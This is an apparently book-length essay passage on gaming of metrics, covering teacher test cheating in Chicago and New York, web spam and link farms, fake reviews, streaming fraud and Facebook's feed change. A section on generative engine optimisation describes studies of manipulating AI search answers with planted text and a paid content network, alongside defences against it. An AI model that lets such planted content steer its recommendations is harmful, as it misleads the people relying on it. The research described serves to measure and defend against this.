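Teaching to the test, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model, does not leave the traces that cheating does. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, cite evidence that much of the gain in scores under high-stakes testing did not carry over to other tests of the same skills. Some of that gain was therefore probably gaming, but the evidence does not give a rate of gaming, because drilling for a test may also teach pupils something useful.

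### When Chicago raised the stakes

Before 1996, the scores served mainly to show parents and teachers how a child was doing. That year the district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. The district could close a school that failed to improve and dismiss or reassign its staff. From 1997, pupils in grades 3 and 6 also needed a minimum score to move to the next grade.

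Averaged over all classes, the two reforms had too small an effect on cheating to distinguish from chance. But in classes one standard deviation below average, one reform raised the probability of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. If the two effects add up, they roughly doubled the usual rate of 1.1%. (The paper's coefficients imply that probation had the larger effect, although its text attributes the larger effect to the promotion rule.) Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Few of their pupils were at risk of repeating a year, and their schools were seldom near probation.

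Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was about 50% more common where teachers tested their own pupils, which the district allowed only in grade 3. It was 65% less common in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers to cheat.

### The retest

In spring 2002 the district's chief executive, Arne Duncan, who had read the research, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest. A few weeks after the original exam, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets. The table shows average reading scores in the test's standard units. A typical pupil gains about 15 units a year.

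| Classes | Gain, 2001 to 2002 | Change on retest | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers, large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Odd answers, no large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Normal answers, large gain | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Random sample (reading and maths) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Pupils may have made less effort on the retest because it did not count towards anything, but that should have lowered scores in every group. The averages are not explained by a few extreme cases either. Reading scores fell by more than seven points in over 80% of the most suspicious classes, while seven points was the biggest fall in any class with normal answers and large gains. The teachers of the classes in the second row probably taught little and cheated to hide it.

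The maths results were less clear. The most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points on the retest but kept a gain of 19.3, more than the 16.9 that the average Chicago class had gained on the original test. The following year's scores did not exist yet, so Jacob and Levitt had to select classes partly by the size of their current gain, and probably included some that had really learned a lot. The retest is strong evidence that most of the suspected classes had cheated, but much weaker evidence of how many cheating classes the method missed, because the random sample had only 24 classes.

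The district investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, it disciplined a substantial number of teachers and dismissed some, whereas Jacob and Levitt knew of only one disciplinary case in the previous decade. They wrote in Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* that a preliminary analysis suggested cheating had declined in 2003.

Most of the Chicago cases looked like the work of individual teachers, although administrators had probably organised the cheating in at least two schools. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, cite a cheating scandal that broke out in Atlanta in 2009. Prosecutors alleged a conspiracy that reached the top of the school system, and a grand jury indicted its former superintendent in 2013.

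### New York's pass mark

Dee and colleagues studied the Regents exams, which secondary-school pupils in New York State had to pass in five core subjects to graduate. The pass mark was 65 out of 100, or 55 for a lower diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, including essays and other open questions. In maths and science, they had to mark any paper scoring between 60 and 64 a second time. Teachers therefore knew which pupils were about to fail and had an official reason to look again.

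Dee and colleagues examined 1.6 million core exams from New York City for the school years 2003–04 to 2009–10. Scores showed clear bunching at both pass marks. The researchers estimated from the size of the bunching that teachers had inflated 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a pass mark. These inflated scores made up 5.7% of all core exams, or about 93,000.

Innocent explanations fit the evidence poorly. Pupils could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores. Retakes could not have caused the bunching, because the main analysis used only first attempts. If second marking had only corrected honest mistakes, it would have moved scores both up and down, but in maths and science almost all the surplus was at exactly 55 and 65. Younger pupils in the city also took tests with important cutoffs,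 but the state marked those tests centrally, and their scores showed no bunching.

Schools widely inflated borderline scores. Ranked by the share they inflated, a school at the 10th percentile inflated 24% and one at the 90th inflated 56%. No sizeable group of schools had a share near zero.

New York's overall rate of 5.7% is a share of individual papers, while Chicago's 4 to 5% is a share of classrooms in which someone altered many answers, so the two are not directly comparable. The effect of the cutoff is easier to see within New York. The two New York rates imply that only about 13% of papers were close enough to a pass mark for a small change to matter. Inflation was nearly eight times as common among those papers as among all papers. One more essay mark in English typically added four points, enough to turn a 63 into a pass but of little use to a pupil on 40.

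### Taking the marking away from schools

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious scores. That May the Board of Regents, which governs the exams, ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. It later barred teachers from marking their own pupils' state exams, starting in January 2013. New York City tried central marking in some schools in 2012. The table gives the share of borderline scores that teachers raised to the 65-point pass mark.

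| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, pilot schools marked centrally | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, all schools marked centrally | none detected | none detected |

The 2012 results are the best evidence for central marking. Both groups faced the same ban and publicity, and officials told the researchers they had not targeted particular schools for the pilot. The fall in 2011 is harder to attribute, because the ban came only three months after the newspaper story. Some teachers may have stopped because they knew reporters were checking. Since no school had central marking without the ban, it isn't clear whether central marking alone would have been enough.

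### Why the teachers did it

In Chicago, cheating rose in weak classes when the scores began to have consequences. Dee and colleagues found no similar effect in New York. Teachers inflated 60% of borderline scores in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city accountability systems took effect, and 42% from 2008 to 2010, when schools faced both. The rate was almost the same in schools that had missed their federal targets (44.1%) as in schools that had met them (43.8%).

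Bonuses did not explain the score inflation either. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per union-represented staff member for meeting targets that included exam pass rates. Teachers in those schools inflated 41.3% of borderline scores, compared with 44.2% in the control schools.

Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably wanted to spare their pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. They reached this view largely by ruling out other explanations, and they had no record of who marked each paper. Some other evidence fits their conclusion. Teachers were less likely to help pupils with disciplinary records or many absences. They also inflated 37% of borderline scores on optional exams in chemistry, physics and advanced maths, so they were not just trying to get pupils through the minimum for graduation. Local habits also mattered, since a subject's past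 rate of inflation in a school strongly predicted its later rate if the same teachers stayed, but barely predicted it if they had all left.

A wish to help pupils may also explain part of what happened in Chicago, where the promotion rule could hold pupils back but had no direct effect on teachers' pay. The gain that motivates gaming can go to someone else, such as a pupil who gets a diploma. Gaming was probably easier in New York, where a teacher could give an essay an extra mark without erasing an answer. There was still bunching on a June 2001 chemistry exam that had only multiple-choice questions, but much less than on similar exams with open questions.

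### What happened to the pupils

Dee and colleagues measured the effects of inflated scores by comparing pupils near the pass mark before and after the reforms, using pupils with other scores to account for wider changes over time. An inflated pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points. The second estimate is much less certain. Its standard error is 5.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to a fall of 20 points.

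Inflation could have both effects because failing affected pupils differently. The researchers estimate that about half of those who narrowly failed after the reforms retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma. Another 23% never passed but would not have graduated anyway. About 17% missed out on a diploma that an inflated score would have given them. The remaining 10% studied more, passed and went on to advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped.

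Score inflation allowed about 1,000 more pupils across the city to graduate each year. If the exam is meant to certify what pupils know, their passes were false, even though many of them were better off.

New York is now removing the main reason to care about the pass mark. Chalkbeat's *NY graduation overhaul* (2025) reported that the state would phase out the exams as a diploma requirement from the 2027–28 school year. Under the New York State Education Department's plan, pupils will still take the exams but will not need to pass them. According to New York Focus (2026), pupils could instead show what they know through work such as projects, presentations or portfolios. If their own teachers mark this work, the motive that Dee and colleagues describe could remain, and inflation would be harder to detect without a common scale and a fixed cutoff.

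## Web search rankings

New York ended score inflation by taking the marking away from schools. Search engines can't do the same, because website owners write most of the evidence used to rank their pages. The search engine is the scorer, the metric is a page's position in the results, and the goal is to show people the pages most useful to them.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means raising a page's position in search results. Some of it improves the page, such as writing a clearer title or making the page load faster. The part that games the rankings is usually called web spam. Castillo and Davison (2011), in *Adversarial Web Search*, quote a test for telling the two apart, under which legitimate work includes "anything that would still be done if search engines did not exist". The test is a little strict, since a summary written only for the results page can still help the person searching.

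### Why links worked

Early search engines relied mainly on the words in a page, so owners stuffed their pages with popular search terms. Some hid the extra words by giving them the same colour as the background. In the late 1990s Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, turned to a sign that owners found harder to fake: links from other people's pages. Their formula, PageRank, gives page p the score

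R(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ R(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages on the web, and the sum covers every page q that links to p. Each of these pages divides its score equally among its L(q) links. The formula describes someone who browses the web at random, following a link with probability d (usually 0.85) and otherwise jumping to any page. R(p) is the share of time this person spends on p, so the average score is 1/N.

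Links were a good sign of a page's quality because people made them for their readers. Linking to a bad page wasted those readers' time and gained the linker nothing. But this was the kind of regularity Goodhart described, and it was observed when nobody was counting links. Once links raised a page's rank, site owners had a reason to make, trade and buy them.

### A link farm

The simplest way to manufacture links is a link farm. Suppose a spammer creates k pages that link only to one target page, and the target links back to all of them. Nobody else links to any of these pages. If each farm page has rank f and the target has rank t, then

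f = (1 − d)/N + d × t/k

t = (1 − d)/N + d × k × f

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = (1 + dk) / ((1 + d)N)

With d = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target's rank is 851/1.85, or about 460 times that of an average page. The target would need links from about 5,400 ordinary pages, each of average rank with ten links, to reach the same rank. If the target linked to outside pages instead of back to the pages that link to it, its rank would be only about 128 times the average.

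The farm's 1,001 pages together hold exactly as much rank as 1,001 average pages, so the farm creates no rank, but the target holds 46% of the total. Doubling the number of farm pages roughly doubles the target's rank, so anyone who can produce pages cheaply can also raise a target's rank cheaply. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* reports that the cost of running a farm had already fallen by a factor of dozens and was still falling.

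Spammers also brought in rank from outside their own sites. They published useful pages that attracted genuine links, bought abandoned domains that still had a good reputation, and posted links in the comments on other people's blogs. Some had motives other than money. In 2004 bloggers coordinated their links so that a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's home page first.

### How much of the web was spam

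Spirin and Han report estimates of web spam from 6% to 22%. The lowest is a share of English-language pages, and the highest is a share of hosts, which are roughly whole websites. Both could be true of the same web if spam hosts have fewer pages than other hosts. For example, if 22 of 100 hosts are spam with 50 pages each, and the other 78 have 200 pages each, then 22% of hosts but only 6.6% of pages are spam.

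The best-documented estimate of how common web spam is comes from *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006). They inspected 17,168 English-language pages, drawn at random from a crawl that Microsoft's search engine made in August 2004, and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam. In separate samples, the share was about 70% for .biz addresses, zero for .edu addresses, and about 25% for pages in French. The 13.8% figure is probably low for the web as a whole, because the crawler prioritised important pages and had already discarded some spam.

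These figures don't measure the share of search results that were spam. That share could be higher, because spammers aim for the top of the ranking, or lower, because search engines try hardest to keep them out of it. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank alone and found that 11 of the top 20 had got there by manipulating links. So in a ranking with no defences against spam, spam was far more common at the top than on the web at large.

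### A year of product reviews

For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results for each from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They got Google's results through Startpage, a service that passes them on. They first collected results in August 2022, then repeated the searches about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

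They counted pages with affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when readers click through to a shop or buy something there. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a simple search engine built for research, and examined 79 million English pages from ClueWeb22, the collection of popular web pages that ChatNoir searches. The last column below is the first percentage divided by the second.

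| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Review pages | Affiliate pages per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 54% | 54 |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 71 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 46 |
| ClueWeb22 | 2.35% | 7% | 34 |

Affiliate pages were 12 times as common in Google's results as in the wider collection. Most of that gap is because the queries asked for reviews, which often carry affiliate links. Relative to the number of reviews, affiliate pages were only about 1.6 times as common in Google's results as in the collection, and twice as common in Bing's. This adjustment is rough, since some affiliate pages are not reviews and the method for recognising reviews was right 79% of the time.

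Pages nearer the top used more repetitive language and had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between position and the average number of links was almost perfect, but it compares averages for each position, so it is weak evidence about any single page. The researchers labelled as spam 9% of the websites that appeared most often on Google, 23% of those on Bing and 31% of those on DuckDuckGo.

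Google substantially updated its ranking eleven times during the study. After the August and September 2022 updates, several spam sites vanished and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages fell sharply. Smaller falls followed the February and April 2023 updates. Affiliate pages slowly returned between updates, but Google's results still had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing's results started out worse and improved more. Over the same period, the pages' vocabulary became steadily more repetitive on all the search engines, so spammers may have been moving to forms of spam that a count of affiliate links would miss.

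An affiliate link is an imperfect sign of gaming because it shows that a website has a motive to rank highly, but not how it got there. Wirecutter, which Bevendorff and colleagues class as an authentic review site, tests products and earns commissions on them. A worthless page that makes its money from advertising may have no affiliate links, and the researchers looked for links from only nine networks. Even the two people who read the pages to classify the websites disagreed in seven cases over whether a site was a magazine or a "review farm" that mass-produces shallow recommendations.

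### Answers written by AI

Many people now read an answer written by a language model instead of a list of links. The system searches the web, selects some pages and passes them to the model, which writes the answer and cites a few of them. Attempts to influence these answers are called generative engine optimisation (GEO).

Sellers of generative engine optimization (GEO) often promise gains of up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) traces this figure to an experiment in which researchers gave a model five pages, one of which they had rewritten. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, with earlier text counting for more. But the model had to use those five pages, whereas a real system must first retrieve a page before citing it. Suppose a rewrite raises the chance of citation after retrieval from 20% to 28%, but lowers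 the chance of retrieval from 50% to 35%. The overall chance of citation falls slightly, from 10% to 9.8%.

In *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test that included the search stage, Martinez reports that rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and 6% less likely to be cited. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain, and gains shrank as more competitors used the same method. In *GEO-BENCH* (2026), Nimase, Chen and colleagues found that the six best rewriting styles moved a product up by roughly one place in a list of ten. An automated search that repeatedly queried the ranking system did better. The study's main ranking model was small and dates from 2024, so current systems may respond differently.

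Deliberate attacks can have larger effects. In an experiment from *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024), manipulated text raised the rate at which an AI system recommended an invented camera from 34% to 59%. The researchers also point out that some effective methods are hard to call attacks. If people search for "the best and cheapest smartphone", a shop that describes its phones in those words is more likely to get a recommendation, whether or not the description is true.

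### A paid network in China

These experiments show what is possible, but not how often anyone does it. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) bought two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and used the accounts that published them to find other accounts. The 1,985 accounts they analysed, on three Chinese publishing platforms, had about 466,000 promotional articles. The typical account on the main platform, Bilibili, had nine followers, so its articles were presumably meant for machines.

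The researchers then asked nine AI assistants, some Chinese and some American, nine shopping questions that the network had targeted. Of the 1,580 different pages that the assistants cited and the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% came from an account in the network. The share rises to 20% if it includes copies on other websites and all other pages that name the client, though some of those pages are genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant cited the network's own accounts most, at 18% of the pages it cited, largely through a publishing platform that Baidu owns. ChatGPT cited none of those accounts directly. All these rates would be lower for questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that the network had targeted.

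In a further test with 14 clients that had run long campaigns, eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the articles, so it isn't clear how much of the 52% the articles caused. Clients with more articles were not named more often, and a separate test of 40 clients gave the same result. Better evidence of an effect comes from a Chinese television programme in March 2026, which showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a product that did not exist. The product had no other publicity, so the service must have been responsible, though a single demonstration doesn't give a success rate.

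Google's AI can cite a company's page without recommending the company. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a consultant's test of 100 searches for business software. When the AI cited a page on which a company had ranked itself first, it left that company out of its recommendation 83% of the time. The consultant sells advice on this subject, and no research paper has yet repeated the test.

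### Google's rules and how long the tactics last

Google used to define spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". Its current policy adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", a change that Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates to 15 May 2026 and describes as a clarification. A guide Google published the same day advises website owners that inauthentic mentions of a product across the web are less helpful than they might seem, because its AI answers depend on its ordinary ranking and spam filters. Google has an interest in discouraging the practice, but there is some independent support for its claim. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues,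 2026) found that AI search engines filter out the older kinds of spam, but that text aimed at the language model itself still works.

Li and colleagues built a defence against such text. In their tests, it cut the success rate of seven kinds of attack from 50% to 6%, while the system still used honest sources 94% as much as before. If a search engine adopted the defence, optimisers could practise getting past it.

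There is little evidence that any tactic works for long. Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found none in which a tactic had a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on how often AI systems find a page. The systems' results can change even without new rules. In one of the studies, the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited for a set of queries overlapped by only 18% with those cited two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

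Sellers of GEO have adapted to this by publishing continually. Among the Chinese network's clients with at least 50 articles, a client's longest campaign typically lasted 196 days. After the television programme used ranked lists as its example, their share of the network's articles on Bilibili fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Other formats replaced them, and the number of active accounts did not fall. Tang and colleagues caution that clients may simply have started to want other formats.

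### Why neither side wins

Researchers in the field of competitive search study rankings as a repeated game, in which publishers see the results, edit their pages and try again. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, a language model does the editing, using information about which texts ranked well in earlier rounds. The game differs from the lender's problem in strategic classification because only one page can come first, whereas a lender can approve everyone who meets the threshold. A trick therefore loses much of its value when every competitor uses it.

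*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds in which language models rewrote lower-ranked pages to resemble the winners, while the ranking model stayed the same. In all six subject areas, the correlation between a page's resemblance to the winners and its quality, as judged by a separate model, fell by between 0.02 and 0.11. In three areas, the researchers also tried rewriting pages towards random targets, and the correlation fell less or not at all. The pages did not generally get worse.

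Real search engines do respond, which limits how long a trick is profitable. Suppose a spam site costs $300 to set up and earns $5 a day until the search engine demotes it. If the search engine shortens the site's life from 200 days to 100, the profit falls from $700 to $200, but starting another site still makes sense. To make spamming unprofitable, the search engine would have to demote sites in less than 60 days, or less than 30 if AI-written text halved the set-up cost.

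Spammers make little money from each visitor, but it adds up. Castillo and Davison cite a 2005 estimate that spammers earned a few dollars per sale from Amazon's or eBay's affiliate programmes and $20 to $40 for each new member of a pornographic site, so they needed millions of page views. Spammers did not know the ranking formula and tried to game any signal they thought it used. Google warns that when an update cancels the effect of spammy links, a site permanently loses any benefit from them.

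A search engine could demote suspicious pages faster, but it would also demote more honest ones. Martinez notes that a strict filter against promotion could penalise small firms that are merely describing their products. A search engine also has no commercial need to remove every spam page. Users can freely switch to a rival, as Spirin and Han point out, so it has to keep spam rare enough that they stay. Spammers also need those users to stay, since a high rank on an abandoned search engine brings no traffic.

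## Online reviews and recommendation systems

Search engines rank pages largely by what website owners write and link to. Shops, travel sites and music services rely more on their users' ratings, plays and comments to help decide which products, hotels and songs to show other people. A higher star rating on Amazon, for example, leads some shoppers to buy a product and probably also moves it up the search results, where more shoppers find it. These platforms aim to show people things they will be glad they chose.

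A seller can fake a metric by buying reviews, and a musician can do it with software that plays a song all night. Content can also be tailored to a metric. If a platform counts comments, a publisher can write posts that start arguments. A search for fake accounts would not detect this because the people arguing are real.

Bought reviews help a seller most when the seller has few genuine ones. Suppose a product has 45 reviews averaging 4.3 stars. Ten bought five-star reviews raise the average to 4.43. If the product had 450 reviews, the same ten would raise it only to about 4.32.

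### Restaurants on Yelp

Yelp uses software to filter out reviews that look suspicious. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used the filtered reviews as a proxy for fake ones and found that roughly 16% of restaurant reviews were filtered. Restaurants with few reviews or recent negative ones had more filtered reviews, while chains had fewer. Restaurants with more competitors nearby received more filtered negative reviews.

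The 16% figure is the share of reviews that the software filtered, not the share of restaurants that cheat. The true share of fake reviews could be higher or lower, because the software can miss fake reviews and filter honest ones. Suppose it filters 160 of 1,000 reviews. If 40 of those are honest and the other 120 are 60% of all the fakes, there are 200 fakes, or 20% of reviews. If half of the filtered reviews are honest and the software misses no fakes, there are 80 fakes, or 8%.

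The pattern across restaurants could also come partly from Yelp's filtering software. If the software is more likely to filter reviews by people who have posted only once, it may filter more reviews of little-known restaurants even when nobody there has cheated. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting trying to buy reviews, and those cases supported their main results.

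### Hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) studied manipulation without deciding which reviews were fake. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. Faking an Expedia review therefore meant paying for a room by credit card, which also revealed the reviewer's identity to the site. The study used reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized American cities, collected in October 2011.

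A simple comparison of TripAdvisor and Expedia would be misleading, because TripAdvisor's users were probably harder to please. At the average hotel, one- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the total on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. Five-star reviews were also less common on TripAdvisor, at 31% against 44%, even though hoteliers could praise themselves there for free.

Mayzlin and colleagues instead asked whether the gap between the sites was wider for hotels whose owners or neighbours had more reason to cheat. The figures in this table are invented.

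| Hotel | Bad reviews on TripAdvisor | Bad reviews on Expedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival next door | 28% | 16% | 12 points |
| No rival nearby | 24% | 15% | 9 points |

The extra three points of bad reviews appear only at hotels with a rival, and only on TripAdvisor, where posting is easy. Fake reviews by the rival would explain this pattern. Harsher TripAdvisor users would not, because they would widen the gap between the two sites at all hotels, with or without a rival. Nor would lower quality at hotels with rivals, because it would lead to more bad reviews on both sites.

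The motive also depends on who owns the rival. A fake review helps a single hotel, but if it is discovered, every hotel with the same owner may suffer. After an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and also removed reviews of other hotels in the group. A company with 41 hotels therefore risks more with each fake review than a family with one. Guests can seldom tell which kind of owner a hotel has, because both may run branches of the same chain. Differences in taste between the two sites' users are therefore unlikely to explain any effect of ownership.

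In the real data, having another hotel within half a kilometre widened the gap in bad reviews by 3.0 percentage points. The gap widened by another 1.7 points if that neighbour was independent, though that estimate is less certain. It was 2.5 points narrower if the neighbour belonged to a company with several hotels. A hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, the average number, had about six extra bad reviews if it was next door to a small independent hotel. The gap in five-star reviews favoured independent hotels with small owners over chain hotels with large owners by 5.5 points, equivalent to about seven extra five-star reviews.

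The evidence that hotels posted bad reviews of their neighbours is stronger than the evidence that they posted good reviews of themselves. A hotel's type of owner was almost unrelated to its share of bad reviews, as one would expect if the neighbours were writing them. The effects of neighbours also persisted when the researchers adjusted for each hotel's age, class and location. The same adjustment roughly halved the effects of ownership on five-star reviews, so unmeasured differences might account for some of the rest. For example, TripAdvisor's users may have liked independent hotels more than Expedia's users did.

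This method cannot measure how often reviews are gamed, because it detects only differences between hotels. If every hotel had posted ten fake reviews of itself, the comparison would not have detected any of them.

### How Amazon sellers bought reviews

Requiring reviewers to buy the product works less well against fake reviews if the seller refunds them. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found 23 such groups, with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests each, though some sellers and reviewers appeared in several groups.

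Recruits searched Amazon for the product by keyword, bought it and posted a five-star review. Sellers preferred them to wait ten days before posting and to write a long review with photos. Sellers refunded the price through PayPal and, for about 15% of products, also offered a commission, averaging $6.24. Amazon labelled the reviews as verified purchases because the recruits had bought the products.

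When a seller pays for a reviewer's purchase of its own product, Amazon passes most of the price back to the seller, so a fake review costs roughly what the product cost to make, plus fees and tax. In an example from He and colleagues, two products both sell for $25. A fake review pays for itself after 2.4 genuine sales if the product costs $15 to make, but takes 8.1 if it costs $20. Buying reviews therefore best suits products that are cheap to make. Fake negative reviews of a rival cost more because the seller must pay the rival's full price, and other competitors share the benefit. This may be why hotels seem to post fake negative reviews of each other, while Amazon sellers mostly buy positive reviews of their own products.

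Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Most of the products were neither new nor badly rated. Once recruitment began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the weekly number of new reviews nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Some of those sales were to the recruited reviewers. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks.

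After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, ratings fell below their earlier level and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, most sharply for products on sale for less than 60 days. Ratings should have stayed high if, as some economists had argued, bought reviews might be fairly harmless because good new products used them, like advertising, to get noticed. Some customers who left one-star reviews may have been punishing a rating they thought was inflated, but that also suggests they felt misled.

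Many sellers cut prices and bought advertising while they were buying fake reviews, so the rise in sales doesn't prove that the reviews worked. A better test came in March 2020, when Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Sherry He and colleagues compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around that time with 1,307 others, matched on age, ratings and number of reviews. The sellers of the 74 products got little benefit from recruiting.

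Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. After recruiting began, the rank number rose by 22% for the unlucky products and fell by 16% for the others, which implies that successful recruiting lowered the number by 31%. (The 2021 draft gives the difference as 45.5%, which is how much higher the number was for the unlucky products.) The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison group had only 74 products.

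Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, compared with 23% for similar products. The deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photos, so Amazon seems to have chosen fairly well. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and the average delay was over 100 days, whereas half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Products kept their better search positions for at least two months after the campaign ended.

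The study by He et al. started with sellers who were already recruiting reviewers, so it does not estimate what share of all Amazon products have bought reviews.

### The US rule against fake reviews

In February 2019, before the United States had a specific rule against fake reviews, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a seller of weight-loss supplements that had bought reviews on Amazon. The FTC adopted a rule in August 2024, and it took effect that October. It bans buying and selling fake reviews, including those written by AI, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. The FTC can seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break the rule.

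The rule raises the penalty for gaming but does not by itself make detection more likely. A seller who arranges refunds in private messages may still expect to go undetected.

AI makes fake reviews cheaper to produce, but more so on some sites than others. Where anyone can post, writing a convincing review is most of the work, and a language model can do it almost for free. On Amazon, someone still has to buy the product, and the seller still has to pay for it. Researchers who want to measure the rule's effect will have to separate it from the effect of cheaper fake text, which became available at about the same time.

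### Fake plays on music services

Most big music services divide royalties according to each artist's share of all plays, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. Fake plays that go unnoticed therefore take money from other artists. Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for 100 million plays, eight million of which are fake. A musician with one million real plays gets $10,000 if the service counts the fake plays and $10,870 if it excludes them.

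Services differ widely in how much fraud they report. The French service Deezer classed 8% of its streams in 2025 as fraudulent, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Apple Music's figure for the same year was two billion streams, less than 0.5% of listening, according to the music distributor RouteNote's report on an interview with the Apple executive who runs the service. Both figures cover only detected fraud, and each company decides what counts as fraud. Deezer sells its tool for detecting AI music, so it gains if the industry takes the problem seriously, while Apple gains if its service looks clean. The real rates may also differ, because Apple Music has no free version, which makes it more expensive to run thousands of fake accounts.

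Fraud is far more common among plays of AI-generated music. Deezer judged up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, but these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of its streams. If that share was the same in 2025, fraudulent plays of them made up at most 2.6% of all streams, or about a third of the fraud Deezer found.

AI helps streaming fraudsters hide fake plays as well as make songs. In March 2026, Michael Smith of North Carolina pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* describes the case as reportedly the first American prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. According to prosecutors cited by The Washington Times (2026), Smith made hundreds of thousands of tracks with AI because the services would have noticed a huge number of plays of one song. A billion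 plays spread over 200,000 tracks, for example, is only 5,000 plays per track.

If fraudsters who are caught only forfeit the royalties from fake plays, they lose little beyond the cost of running the accounts. Apple therefore also charges fines, and 9to5Mac's *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming* reports that these now range from 10% to 50%. If the fine is a share of what the fake plays would have earned, and running the accounts costs nothing, Apple would have had to catch 80% of fake plays to make fraud unprofitable at the old maximum of 25%. At 50%, catching 67% is enough. Apple says that manipulation fell by 30% in 2023, but detected fraud can also fall because people have become better at hiding it.

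### Facebook's 2018 feed change

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that led to what it called meaningful social interactions. Its ranking gave more weight to comments and shares, particularly between friends and relatives. The company said it wanted people to spend less time passively scrolling and more time talking to people they knew.

Publishers and political parties could raise their scores on Facebook without fake accounts, because angry posts attract comments. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which Facebook researchers warned that both groups were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half to 80% of its output, and blamed Facebook's new ranking system.

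An argument with 300 comments is a success if Facebook's goal is more conversation. But Facebook also said it made the change so that people would feel better for having used the site, and the party raised its score by working against that goal.

The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own conduct, and the team had a reason to blame the ranking for its negative posts. Politics in Poland may also have become more hostile for other reasons. A stronger test would follow the hotel study's method and compare the same parties' posts on Facebook with their posts on a site that had not changed its ranking.

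## LIBOR and company accounts

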